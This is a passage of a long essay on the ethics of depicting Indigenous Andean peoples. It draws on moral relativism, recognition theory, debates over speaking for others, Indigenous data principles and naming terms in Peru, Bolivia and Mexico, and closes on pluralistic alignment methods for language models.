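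Slurs, unlike most thick terms, convey some contempt even when a writer is reporting someone else's words. Readers who are told that Pam called a show lewd don't assume that the reporter disapproves of it, but some of the contempt comes through in a report that Pam called Hans a "kraut". A historian can therefore quote Matto on the "abjection" of villagers without endorsing her, but quotation marks do less to distance the historian from *indio* where readers hear it as a slur.

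"Respect" also covers two attitudes, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished in 1977. *Appraisal respect* means thinking well of a person or their qualities. *Recognition respect* means giving some fact about people, such as their having a view of their own, its proper weight in deciding what to do. Indigenistas showed a great deal of appraisal respect, admiring endurance, crafts and ancestors. They showed less recognition respect. The delegates at Pátzcuaro advised governments to consider villagers' feelings about resettlement, but also advised them on how to overcome villagers' refusal. Admirers of the movement point to its praise, while critics point to the decisions that left villagers out, and both descriptions can be accurate.

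### Relativists, universalists and pluralists

Suppose painters in Lima think a grave face and regional dress show respect, while people in a mining town think respect requires a relaxed pose and a beer on the table. Philosophers disagree about what kind of conflict this is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of relativism. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that moral disagreement between societies is deep and widespread. Metaethical relativism is the philosophical claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On the metaethical view, the painters and the miners may both be right, each by their own standard.

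Relativism does little to solve the practical problem, because relativists disagree about whether to use the standards of a depiction's own time or those of the present, the very choice the rule's author hoped they would settle. An *agent relativist* judges people by the standards of those who acted, which for Sabogal means the standards of Sabogal's circle. An *appraiser relativist* uses the standards of whoever is judging, which here means ours.

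They also need to know what counts as a society. In *Interlude*, a chapter on relativism, the British philosopher Bernard Williams mentions the relations between Ghana's central government and what remained of traditional Ashanti society. Whether a group is "a society" in the relevant sense may be the main dispute. If Livitaca is a society, its delegates' standard governs there, but if it is only a district of Peru, Lima's might. Much of the argument over indigenismo was about this question.

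Relativism doesn't lead to a rule of tolerance as easily as people suppose. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams calls it confused to derive universal toleration from relativism, since the demand to tolerate would then apply to everyone, whatever their culture held. Relativist premises don't dictate a policy either. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's, a view that Franz Boas and his students had done most to spread. Manuel Gamio, who also studied under Boas, held much the same view but planned to blend Mexico's cultures into one.

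Critics object that relativists have no basis for condemning their own society's conventions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, most relativists reply that such criticism doesn't need a foundation outside every culture. Indigenismo partly supports this reply, since Bonfil could hold officials to their own promise to preserve what was valuable in Indigenous cultures. It is less clear what a relativist should say about Reinaga, who rejected the officials' premises and still considered the officials wrong.

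A universalist, or moral objectivist, thinks that moral judgements are true or false for everyone. On this view, the painters and the miners can't both be right if they really contradict each other, but perhaps they don't. Different societies may apply the same value under different conditions. *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) presents this possibility alongside the relativist's answer. The painters rejected contempt by praising what racists despised, and the miners, if Jorge Coronado's reading is correct, rejected it by posing as a manager would.

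Relativists answer that this can't explain every disagreement, such as whether it is right to sacrifice one innocent person for a hundred others. The dispute over assimilation seems to be one of these harder cases. Gamio and Reinaga both thought contempt was wrong, but Gamio wanted a mixed nation and Reinaga wanted Indian thought and Indian power. A universalist has to say that at least one of them was mistaken and explain how anyone could find out.

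Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, rejected the assumption that every genuine question has a single true answer and that all the true answers fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* describes his *value pluralism* as the view that there are many genuine values, which often conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. Candour about suffering and the dignity of the sitter are both genuine values. Jorge Icaza sacrificed much of his subjects' dignity to be candid about the estates, and a studio photographer did the reverse. A more talented artist might have lost less, but Berlin would not expect anyone to preserve both values in full.

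Some readers have thought pluralism no different from relativism. Berlin replied that a relativist treats values like a preference for white or black coffee, with nothing to discuss, whereas a pluralist thinks people can understand one another's values even when they choose differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this contrast is weak, since people who take milk can understand those who don't. Berlin had a better reply, which was that all human beings share a core of values and can therefore agree that slavery is immoral. A pluralist can thus reject the cannibal story outright and still leave questions of dress and posture open.

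Berlin also gave some guidance for choosing. He said the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering, and beyond that "the concrete situation is almost everything". He sympathized with the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who condemned Rome for crushing the cultures of Asia Minor, which might have contributed something. For the same reason, he would have had reason to distrust a plan to dissolve Indigenous peoples into one nation, however generous its terms.

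Pluralism seems the best account of most disputes over depiction, because it explains why decent and informed people still disagree when they agree on the facts. It is less helpful when someone has to make a decision by a deadline.

### Judging people who are dead

Williams thought that whatever truth there is in relativism depends on the distance between outlooks. Two outlooks are in *real confrontation* when some group could live by either of them. The confrontation is *notional* when people know of both but at least one is no longer a real option. Nobody today can take up the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai without losing touch with reality or deceiving themselves. In such cases, Williams thought, words like "right" and "wrong" are out of place, a view he called the *relativism of distance*. This relativism does not extend to science. Nobody can now live as a believer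 in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, but we can still say that the theory was false.

Williams didn't think we could suspend judgment between living cultures, because he thought that all confrontations between cultures in the modern world are real ones. So the relativism of distance gives no one a reason to avoid judging between a museum in Lima and a village near Cuzco. It also gives little reason to avoid judging the indigenistas of 1930, since a teacher could still ask an AI system for a text in their spirit and believe every word.

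It might protect the Incas, but Williams warned that many moral tales about remote societies only use those societies "as a source of emblems and aspirations". This describes much of the indigenista past quite well. He also made an exception for justice, because past societies had their own conceptions of it and ours partly descend from them. He endorsed asking of any old hierarchy whether people accepted its justification only because of the power it was supposed to justify. The same question applies to the man who kissed a landlady's feet in Cuzco, whose gesture might be read as contentment.

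Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that Williams draws the line between real and notional confrontations in the wrong place. If a real option is one that people could authentically live by, a group of Western liberals could not adopt the outlook of a Yemeni village, so notional confrontations exist today after all. They could not become Victorians either, yet Williams never meant to exempt Victorians from judgment. Fricker also asks why being unable to adopt an outlook should stop anyone from judging it, and sees no reason why justice alone should be an exception.

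She proposes a *relativism of blame* in place of Williams's view. Her example is a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago because nearly everyone thought it proper discipline. We can say that he did wrong, but we should not blame him, because at that point in history he was not in a position to see that it was wrong. A master who did see that caning was brutal, and carried on, is open to blame. For those who merely shared the thinking of their time, she suggests a milder response, *moral-epistemic disappointment*.

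Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams with a new reading of what he meant by an "outlook". Whether that defence succeeds matters little for indigenismo, since Gray's distance relativist also allows judgement of the recent past. Fricker's distinction between the act and the person is more useful here. Matto's comparison of a servant to a faithful dog was demeaning, and disappointment in Matto herself seems about right. Lázaro Cárdenas is a harder case, because his speech at Pátzcuaro contained much of the objection to the policy he was recommending.

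This bears on whether the later rejection of indigenismo was moral progress or only a change of taste. *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* (2010) observes that people know sincere majorities once held appalling views, yet still don't regard their own outlook as one option among many. Confidence alone doesn't show that an outlook is right, since the delegates at Pátzcuaro were also confident in theirs.

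A better test, which Williams discussed in later work, is whether the losing side could have recognized the winners' reasons as an improvement by its own standards. Part of the case against indigenismo passes this test. Gamio had written that no people should impose its culture by force, so he would have understood an argument that schools and resettlement were imposing a culture more gently. The discovery that villagers had been writing and petitioning all along also corrected a factual mistake. Other changes look more like fashion. The social scientists of 1965 were sure that "Indian" was giving way to "peasant", but within a generation Indigenous movements had made that prediction look dated.

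Change can also bring losses. Williams argued that when people come to distrust a concept and stop using it, they lose what it helped them recognize. Arguedas had defended the word "Indian" on similar grounds at the round table.

### What a picture can do to the people in it

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* that withholding respect can do damage. People learn from others the languages in which they define themselves, and they keep doing so in dialogue with what those others see in them, sometimes in a struggle against it. If a society keeps showing people a demeaning picture of themselves, some will adopt it. Taylor cites the view that since 1492 Europeans have projected an image of Indigenous peoples as inferior and uncivilized, and have often been able to impose it by conquest. Frantz Fanon, the anticolonial writer, considered such images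 the colonizers' main weapon.

Taylor offers a history of ideas and does not measure how often misrecognition wounds people. The Andean evidence is mixed. Customers who had studios whiten their portraits may have absorbed a low view of their own faces. The Livitaca delegates lived among people who called villagers cannibals, yet they still wrote to the newspaper. Both cases are compatible with Taylor's claim that misrecognition *can* wound.

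Taylor presumes that any culture that has sustained a whole society over a long period has something important to offer everyone, but he treats this as a starting hypothesis that only study can confirm. A listener who judges an Indian raga by the standards of Bach's keyboard music will miss the point, and has to acquire new standards on the way to a verdict. Nobody can demand a favourable verdict in advance, so Taylor does not think praise is the remedy. Praise given on request is condescending, and it values other people for resembling us.

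He is equally critical of a remark attributed to the novelist Saul Bellow, that he would be glad to read the Zulu Tolstoy when there is one. The remark assumes that excellence must take a familiar form and that the Zulus have not yet produced any. José Carlos Mariátegui admired Indigenous people but made both assumptions about them when he wrote that an Indigenous literature was still to come.

The philosopher K. Anthony Appiah replied to Taylor in *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994), the expanded edition of Taylor's essay. Appiah grants that people may need to replace a hateful story about their group with a better one. But the better story comes with its own script for the proper ways to be a member, so a person who wanted to escape contempt may find that one kind of tyranny has replaced another. A recent Big Think interview presents his view of identity as a spectrum,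 from the struggle for recognition to inquisitorial policing.

There are several such scripts for Indigenous people, many of them flattering. Alcida Ramos found one in activists' campaigns, which portrayed the Indian as incorruptible. Aníbal Quijano applied another when he treated an Indian union leader as someone becoming something other than Indian. Marisol de la Cadena's acquaintances in Cuzco, who considered themselves both Indigenous and mestizo, would fit neither script.

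Taylor partly answers this warning, since an identity that people negotiate in dialogue need not be fixed, and he himself objects to any politics that ends by making everyone the same. Appiah's view is close to his, and in later lectures Appiah names Taylor among his largest intellectual debts. The warning still applies to anyone who makes pictures in quantity, because a girl in Cuzco who sees a hundred dignified portraits of the same stoic weaver learns that she is expected to look that way.

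In *Rethinking Recognition*, Nancy Fraser makes an argument related to Mariátegui's. She grants that demeaning images do psychological harm, but thinks that treating this harm separately from economic injustice makes group identities more rigid and draws attention away from that injustice. A respectful portrait of a man who cooks unpaid in a landowner's house can leave out the landowner, so by Fraser's reasoning the handout should identify who owned the fields.

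### Being unsure which standard is right

Even if these objections show that nobody knows which standard is right, they don't show that every standard is equally good. That is itself a strong claim about standards, and uncertainty doesn't support it. Similarly, someone who can't tell which of two witnesses is lying has no reason to think that both are telling the truth, or that a third account which contradicts them both is equally likely.

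A writer who is uncertain which standard is correct can still compare many depictions. A handout about the 1930s might, for example, call the villagers savages who eat human flesh, call them a silent people who endure like the earth, or report that some of them wrote to the newspapers to ask for justice. Scholars would reject the first description, human rights standards exclude it, and the villagers' own letters contradict its portrayal of them. The second would have pleased Sabogal's circle and violates no human right, but scholars would call it a painter's idea, and it fails as plain description. The third is at least acceptable under all six standards unless the audience is hostile, so the writer has good reason to choose it without knowing which standard is correct.

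Comparing the sentences under one standard at a time avoids a problem with assigning each standard a probability and adding up the results. Adding them up requires deciding how many offences against scholarly accuracy equal one insult to a village, and Berlin denied that any such exchange rate exists.

The method cannot settle a dispute in which each option wins under a different standard. A village might ask that a school text leave out the years of forced labour because its children are tired of pity, while historians consider those years the main thing to know. Whoever decides will wrong someone either way. One relevant consideration is Williams's view that we should not try to fix our own values in later generations, but can leave them knowledge and the means of free inquiry. Pupils can more easily correct a text that omits the forced labour if it lists sources where they can read about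 it.

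## Who can speak for the group being depicted

If a people's view of its own name and private ceremonies is close to decisive, a writer has to find out what that view is. For the villagers in the teacher's handout, the evidence is letters that delegates sent to newspapers, books by a few Quechua intellectuals, statements by present-day organizations, and much writing by outsiders. Any of these sources could misrepresent what most villagers thought. *Standing* is the right to have one's view count when others depict a group. Every villager has some standing when others portray the village, but that doesn't entitle any one of them to speak for the rest.

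### Speaking for others

The philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because they said her books were disempowering Native authors. Cameron agreed. Alcoff thinks Cameron was right to agree if the books had that effect, since she had meant to help.

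A speaker's identity affects how listeners understand a statement and whether they believe it, and privileged people have often made others' position worse by speaking for them. Some feminists concluded that they should speak only for themselves. Alcoff rejects this as a general rule because there is no sharp line between speaking for people and speaking about them, and because if some people stay silent, listeners hear only those who are already talking. If an AI system declined to describe Andean villagers because it doesn't belong to a village, pupils would still get their picture of the villagers from Sabogal's prints.

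Linda Alcoff asks people who want to speak for others to examine why they want to speak, how their social position affects what they say, to whom they are accountable, and what effects their words are likely to have. Accountability is the hardest of these for a language model. Native writers could confront the author Anne Cameron at a book fair, but a village may never see a model's depiction of it, and if it does and objects, it has to complain to a company abroad.

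*Can the Subaltern Speak?* (Spivak, 1988) criticizes intellectuals who claim only to pass on what the oppressed say. "Subaltern" here means people so low in the social order that they have almost no way to make themselves heard. Spivak is responding to a conversation in which the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze agreed that the masses know their situation perfectly well and need no intellectual to represent them. She argues that the two philosophers still decide which prisoners and workers to mention and how to interpret their words, while they "represent themselves as transparent".

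Gayatri Spivak calls someone who represents people politically a proxy, and a depiction of them a portrait. Her example of a proxy comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that French smallholders had no organization of their own and so acquired a representative, Louis Napoleon, who was also their master. When a model writes "the villagers value silence" in an even tone, the sentence is a portrait that readers can easily mistake for a proxy's statement. Adding "according to Sabogal's circle" would show whose portrait it is.

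Spivak doubts that intellectuals can recover the views of people at the bottom of a society from records kept by those above them, but she doesn't want intellectuals to stop depicting people. When the British banned widow-burning in Bengal in 1829, they presented themselves as rescuing the women, while Indian defenders of the practice answered that the women wanted to die. Spivak could not find the women's own account on either side. The critic Benita Parry objected that Spivak overlooked colonized people whose views historians can recover. The Livitaca letters support Parry, at least for people who could get a letter published in a Cuzco newspaper.

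### The member who happens to be present

A writer who consults members of a group can still hear from an unrepresentative few. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò recalls a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor whose Nigerian parents entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers. He had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind, and he writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

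Schools, immigration law and money affect which members of a group reach a newsroom or a seminar, so those who do differ systematically from those who don't. Treating those who are present as speaking for the whole group contributes to what Táíwò calls *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged people control its agenda and resources. Language models have a similar problem, because people who never go online write little of the text that models are trained on. Táíwò cites an estimate that 44 per cent of the world's population has no internet access.

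Táíwò concedes that deference is often better than what came before it, and that the person deferred to may know more than anyone else in the room, but he objects to making it the rule. He would rather build arrangements that bring in people who are absent, as residents of Flint, Michigan, did after the city changed its water supply in 2014. State officials insisted that the water was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents, who knew that the water smelled, gave their neighbours test kits and worked with scientists whose laboratories could measure the lead and show that the report was false.

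An opponent could misuse this argument to disqualify every Indigenous scholar. Marker (2003), in *Indigenous voice, community, and epistemic violence*, draws on the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith to describe how outsiders dismiss traditional speakers as illogical and educated ones as inauthentic, which leaves the visiting anthropologist to speak for the group. A Quechua professor's distance from village life is a reason to attribute the view to that professor and look for other views, but not to prefer a professor from Lima, who is usually even further from village life.

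Wendy Salkin argues in *Speaking for Others* that people become informal representatives when an audience treats them as such, for instance by relying on their word about what the group wants. This can happen without an election or even the person's knowledge, and Townsend and Lupin observe that it can continue after the person disowns the role. A model that quotes one Quechua poet and then writes "the Quechua believe" makes the poet a spokesperson in this way.

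Salkin would allow an audience to treat one person as speaking for a group only if the audience can reasonably believe that the person knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorization, and if there is no special objection. She admits these conditions are difficult to meet, so most quotations should be attributed only to the person quoted. Representatives of oppressed groups also have duties to consult the people they speak for and to tolerate their dissent, which answers part of Táíwò's worry.

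Salkin defends some outsiders who speak for a group, such as those who do so at members' request or when members would risk serious harm by speaking for themselves. She is stricter when a group's oppressors justified their rule by claiming that its members could not govern themselves. In that case, she argues, outsiders should defer to the group unless it has authorized them and they remain in conversation with it. Most indigenistas would not meet both conditions.

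### Minorities within minorities

A leader with a mandate may still speak against part of the group. Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, had a rule that admitted the children of men who married outside the pueblo but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member whose children were excluded, challenged the rule in court, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court let the rule stand. A writer who asked the pueblo's council who belonged would have got a different answer than one who asked Martinez.

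The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in the 1990s that protecting a group's customs can strengthen the men who control its women. Critics reply that colonial governments used women's suffering to justify their rule, as the British did with widow-burning. Women who criticize their leaders may also want self-government. In March 2001 Comandanta Esther, of the Zapatista movement in southern Mexico, asked the Mexican Congress to recognize Indigenous rights. In the same speech she described the harsh treatment of women in the villages and insisted that the women knew which customs were good and which were bad, a judgement the delegates at Pátzcuaro had in effect left to officials.

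Translation can hide women's views before anyone can disagree with them. *Studying Indigenous Peoples' Politics* (Falleti, 2024) describes interviews with Wichí women in northern Argentina. The women said little in Spanish but talked much more through a Wichí interpreter, who sometimes reduced a long speech to one Spanish sentence. In those cases, a model that learned about the women from notes in Spanish would have only the shortened version.

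### The UN Declaration and the CARE principles

The UN General Assembly's 2007 declaration, reproduced in Department of Justice Canada's *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2020), addresses several of these questions. Article 15's clause on education and public information covers Indigenous peoples' cultures, histories and aspirations. A handout that shows only a people's ancient glory and present misery leaves out their aspirations. The same article requires states to consult the peoples concerned when taking measures against prejudice.

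Article 16 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples the right to establish media in their own languages. States must ensure that state-owned media reflect Indigenous cultural diversity, but they need only encourage private media to do so, while still protecting freedom of expression. An AI company, if it counts as media at all, would usually count as private. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including designs, oral traditions and literatures. This right applies more directly to a picture that copies a village's weaving pattern than to a paragraph about how the villagers lived.

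Under Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an Indigenous people has the right to determine its own identity or membership according to its customs. Under Article 13, it has the right to choose names for its communities, places and persons. Under Article 18, it has the right to take part in decisions that affect its rights, through representatives it has chosen by its own procedures. A developer that hires an Indigenous adviser has not consulted a people in the sense of Article 18, because the developer chose the adviser.

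None of these articles gives a people a veto over what others write about it. The declaration is not a treaty, and most of its duties fall on states. Dissenters can also rely on it, since Article 44 guarantees all the rights equally to men and women, and Article 46 requires those exercising them to respect everyone's human rights. In a case like Martinez's, the council could appeal to Article 33 and Martinez to Articles 44 and 46. She would probably have the better argument, because Article 46 limits how anyone may exercise the other rights.

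The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) concern data, including the material developers use to build AI models. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019 to complement earlier principles for making scientific data easy to find and reuse. *Indigenous Data Governance* reproduces the principle on authority, under which Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies should be able to determine how data represent and identify them. The 1912 census of Cuzco would clearly fail this standard because its interviewers overruled people's descriptions of themselves.

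*CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), a later statement by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, describes CARE as a minimum and gives priority to local standards where they exist. It calls for applying CARE to existing data as well as new data, so a developer could not exempt old training material because of its age. Its list of local standards covers Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, the Sámi of northern Europe, and Asia, but not Latin America. For Andean villagers, a developer would have to start from CARE itself and ask organizations in the region. The developer would then have to decide who has authority in a village where the mayor, the community assembly and the weavers disagree.

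### Councils, scholars, surveys, artists and neighbours

Each possible source is better evidence for some things than for others:

| Source | What it can best establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elected or traditional body | An authorized position on names, ceremonies and designs | Leaders may protect themselves or override a smaller community |
| Indigenous scholars | The history of a dispute and the evidence in local languages | Their education and careers set them apart from most members |
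| Survey | How many members hold a view | Results depend on the question and on who counts as a member |
| Artists | What a respectful depiction might look like | Their taste is their own, and many sell to outsiders |
| Ordinary members | Daily life and which words hurt | A few interviews can't show what is typical |

An elected leader can share an Indigenous identity with people and still oppose them. *Inventing the indigenous*, O'Toole's review of Juanita Roca-Sánchez's 2025 book on Bolivia, recounts a 2011 dispute over a protected area known as TIPNIS. President Evo Morales, who is Aymara, planned a highway through it. Local Indigenous groups opposed the road, while highland Indigenous groups, peasants and coca growers stood to gain from it. Winning a national election did not make Morales's view of the road the residents' view.

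People in much smaller communities disagree too. De la Cadena and Starn (2009) mention in *Indigeneidad* that an Inupiat corporation in Kaktovik, Alaska, supported oil development in a wildlife refuge, while others from Kaktovik opposed it. A writer who assumed that Indigenous people are natural environmentalists would misdescribe the corporation, but its view alone would not represent everyone in Kaktovik.

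Surveys can correct for such accidents of selection, but they can disagree with each other, and an average can conceal the opinions of the people most involved in a group's life. In 2016 the *Washington Post* asked 504 Native Americans about the name of the Washington Redskins, an American football team, and nine in ten said it did not offend them. Four years later the psychologist Stephanie Fryberg and colleagues surveyed 1,021 Native Americans. About half found the name offensive, and the share was higher among people who often took part in Native cultural practices.

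The choice of source should depend on what is being decided. A body that the group's members recognize is the right one to ask whether outsiders may see a ceremony. Ordinary members are better judges of whether a word is an insult, because they hear it in everyday life.

### Naming people in Peru, Bolivia and Mexico

Spanish has four common words for people like those in the handout: *indio* (Indian), *indígena* (Indigenous), *campesino* (peasant) and *originario* (roughly, original inhabitant). *Indio* began as a colonial label. De la Cadena and Starn trace *indígena* to Latin and note that colonizers once used it as a synonym for "pagan". Both words have since gained other uses.

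In Peru, the constitution of 1920 recognized "communities of *indígenas*", so in the 1930s villages could use the word to support their claims to land. Velasco's government replaced *indígena* with *campesino* in 1969, and "peasant community" is still the legal title of many highland villages. Many highlanders reject the term *indígena*, which Peruvians often associate with the Amazon. The 2017 census avoided this problem in the highlands by offering "Quechua" as an answer, and about 22 per cent of people aged 12 and over chose it. That figure might well have been smaller if the census had offered only *indígena*.

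Bolivia's revolutionary government promoted *campesino* (peasant) after 1952 as a promise of equal citizenship. Critics said the word reduced Aymara and Quechua people to a social class. Fausto Reinaga and other indianistas reclaimed *indio* as the name of a people in revolt, but a stranger who uses it in a La Paz market is still likely to insult someone. Peasant unions kept *campesino*, lowland organizations generally preferred *indígena*, and highland organizations that wanted to restore the *ayllus*, the traditional Andean communities, chose *originario*. The 2009 constitution combines the three words as *indígena originario campesino*. In 2011, the groups this phrase was supposed to unite split over a planned road through TIPNIS, an indigenous territory and national park.

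In Mexico, *indígena* is the usual official word and draws fewer objections, partly because official nationalism relied on the idea of Indigenous people as ancestors of the mestizo. But the Mixe linguist Yásnaya Aguilar argues that it describes the political position of nations without a state of their own, not a shared culture. *Originario* has a narrower meaning in Mexico City, where the 2017 constitution uses it for the city's old towns and neighbourhoods and has a separate term for Indigenous communities whose members came from elsewhere. A Mixe family that moved there from Oaxaca is Indigenous but not *originaria* in that legal sense.

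So a model that always replaced *indio* with *originario* would make a mistake in Mexico City and take a political side in La Paz. It would do better to use the most specific description the evidence supports. For the handout, "Quechua-speaking villagers from Livitaca" is safer than "the Quechua", since a villager in the 1930s may have felt loyal to their village but not to all Quechua speakers. If a document from the period contains *indio*, the model can quote the word and explain it once, because silently changing it would hide from pupils how officials spoke about the villagers.

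### Rigoberta Menchú and David Stoll

Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya woman from Guatemala, claimed to speak for others. In Paris in 1982, aged 23, she told her life story to the anthropologist Elisabeth Burgos-Debray, who edited the recordings into a book. Menchú described poverty, land disputes, and the killing of her parents and a brother during a war between the army and left-wing guerrillas. "My personal experience is the reality of a whole people," she said on the first page. The book is a *testimonio*, a Latin American form in which a witness tells a life story on behalf of a community. The book made her famous abroad, and she won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1992.

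David Stoll, an American anthropologist, interviewed people in Rigoberta Menchú's home region and compared their accounts with hers. In *Rigoberta Menchú and the Story of All Poor Guatemalans* (1999), he argued that her father's long land dispute was mainly with his K'iche' in-laws, whereas her own book emphasizes rich landowners of non-Maya descent. He found that she had attended Catholic boarding schools, although she had said she never went to school. He also concluded that she had not watched soldiers burn her brother alive in a town square, as she described. Stoll accepted that the army had killed her relatives. More broadly, he argued that foreign readers had mistaken a version of the war that suited the guerrillas for the view of all poor Guatemalans, many of whom felt trapped between two armies.

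Menchú answered that she had told her people's story along with her own. She said she had worked as a servant at the school and had kept quiet about it to protect the nuns. Literary scholars added that a *testimonio* speaks for a community and that readers should not treat it as a sworn statement. This explains why she might include other people's experiences, but it is a weaker defence of her claim to have seen them herself.

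Marker accuses Stoll of wanting anthropologists to decide which Indigenous voices are authentic. He compares the dispute with his own work among the Lummi, a Coast Salish people in Washington State. The Lummi described racism in the local high school, often without dates or details, and white residents dismissed the stories as exaggerations. Marker collected documents and interviews that supported the stories. A Lummi woman told him this would change little, because the people at the university already knew.

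His example shows how a demand for details can serve as an excuse for ignoring people. But Marker presents Stoll's findings mainly as discrepancies over numbers and places, and says little about the other Mayas Stoll interviewed, who also had standing to speak for the group. Stoll's critics replied that people in a region the army had long controlled had reason to be careful about what they told a foreigner. That is a good reason to treat the interviewees' statements with caution, but not to discard them.

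In February 1999 a truth commission set up under the peace agreement attributed 93 per cent of the violations it documented to state forces and their allies, and found that the state had committed acts of genocide against Maya groups. These findings strongly support Menchú's account of the war, but they don't establish where she was when her brother died. She still had standing to speak about the war, even though parts of her story were inaccurate. A school text could quote her as a witness to the army's violence, explain that her book mixes her experiences with other people's, and add the views of villagers who supported neither side.

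### Keeping a record of the consultation

Whoever writes a rule or a sensitive text can keep a short record for each disputed choice, so that others can see how far the evidence goes:

1. State the choice, with its place and period, such as which word to use for villagers near Cuzco in the 1930s.
2. List the people whose views the writer used, when they expressed them, in what language, and who translated or edited their words. Mark who answered a request and who had simply published something.
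3. Note who authorized each person to speak for others. If nobody did, attribute the view to that person alone.
4. Write down what they disagreed about, in their own terms where possible.
5. Name the people who are missing and the reason, paying particular attention to women, the young, the poor and those who speak only the local language.
6. Give the decision, the reason for it, and a way for members of the group to object.

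For the handout, the list of people would include the Livitaca delegates, who wrote as representatives of their district, and José Carlos Mariátegui, who wrote as an outsider. The entry on disagreement would contrast the delegates' letters with Mariátegui's view that Indigenous literature was still to come. The list would omit most women of the district, villagers who never wrote to a newspaper, and everyone who lives there now. A model answering a teacher in a few seconds can't interview any of them, but the developer could consult present-day residents before another teacher asks.

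## How a model or its rules can accommodate several standards

A developer that consults widely may hear several conflicting views. Suppose it asks 1,000 people whether indigenista art is respectful and gets the four answers below. These figures and all later calculations about the same 1,000 people are hypothetical.

| Is indigenista art respectful? | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it honoured people whom others despised | 550 | 55% |
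| It meant well but was condescending | 300 | 30% |
| That depends on the artist and the work | 120 | 12% |
| No, outsiders took the place of people who could depict themselves | 30 | 3% |

Suppose also that the 30 people who answered no are the only villagers in the sample. Real villagers would disagree with each other, but the simple case makes it easier to follow what happens to a small group's view.

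*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect such disagreement. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives different answers in the same proportions as a population does. Under *Overton pluralism*, it gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. Under *steerable pluralism*, it answers faithfully from one perspective when asked. All three describe a model's output, so a developer can aim for them without accepting value pluralism as a philosophical thesis.

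### Answering in proportion

For a question x, an answer y and a population g, distributional pluralism requires that

P(the model answers y to x) ≈ P(a member of g answers y to x)

Under this rule, about 55 of every 100 users who ask about indigenista art learn that it was a tribute, and about 3 learn of the villagers' objection. A user would have to ask 99 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the objection at least once.

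This behaviour is right for some purposes, such as trying out a questionnaire on a model before paying for a survey of the public. But Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional model gives common opinions more often even when they are harmful. They also ask whose distribution a general product like ChatGPT should match, which the formula does not specify. If g is the population of Peru or the world, the residents of a few highland districts will hardly affect the model's answers, whereas the objection might be the most frequent answer if g is only those residents.

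Researchers often measure the gap between a model's answers and a population's with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions match and, on the usual scale, 1 when they do not overlap. A model that never gave the villagers' answer, but kept the other three in proportion, would be only about 0.12 from the 1,000 people's answers. The closest match Sorensen and colleagues found in their tests of language models was 0.22. A model could therefore do very well on this measure and still leave out the answer given by the people depicted.

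### Giving every reasonable answer

The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues generalize it to any question x:

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to x contains everything in W(x), either as a list or as a synthesis. For the art question, such a model would explain all four views, so every user would learn of the villagers' objection.

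That depends on whether the objection counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Three per cent is probably not a significant swath. A developer who required 5 per cent support would exclude the villagers' view. Requiring only 2 per cent would include it, but would also let in any prejudice that met the same threshold.

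The evidence test serves the villagers better. They could cite the letters of the Livitaca delegates and Quechua song as evidence that people in the highlands were already depicting themselves. But someone has to judge that evidence, and annotators who had read only the painters' admirers might not know the letters exist. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, says the target should be views whose relevance or defensibility people have elicited or validated, even if they are not the most common. A small group's views could therefore be included, provided that someone asks the group about them.

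The wording of the question also matters. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct, and so not a matter of open disagreement, if people can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority across various backgrounds would agree with it. If the developer simplified the survey question to "Was any indigenista art respectful?", the first three groups, 97 per cent of respondents, could all say yes. A careless developer would record "yes" as correct and have the model state it as fact. Requiring agreement "across various backgrounds" should prevent this, since everyone from one background said no, but the developer can apply that requirement only if the survey recorded people's backgrounds.

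Giving four views the same space can also mislead readers into thinking that opinion divides evenly, a problem known as false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. For a depicted group, the answer also needs to say who disagrees, because "3 per cent disagree" makes the villagers sound like cranks. "Most of those surveyed saw a tribute, but the villagers among them did not" describes the same split and gives readers a reason to take the minority seriously.

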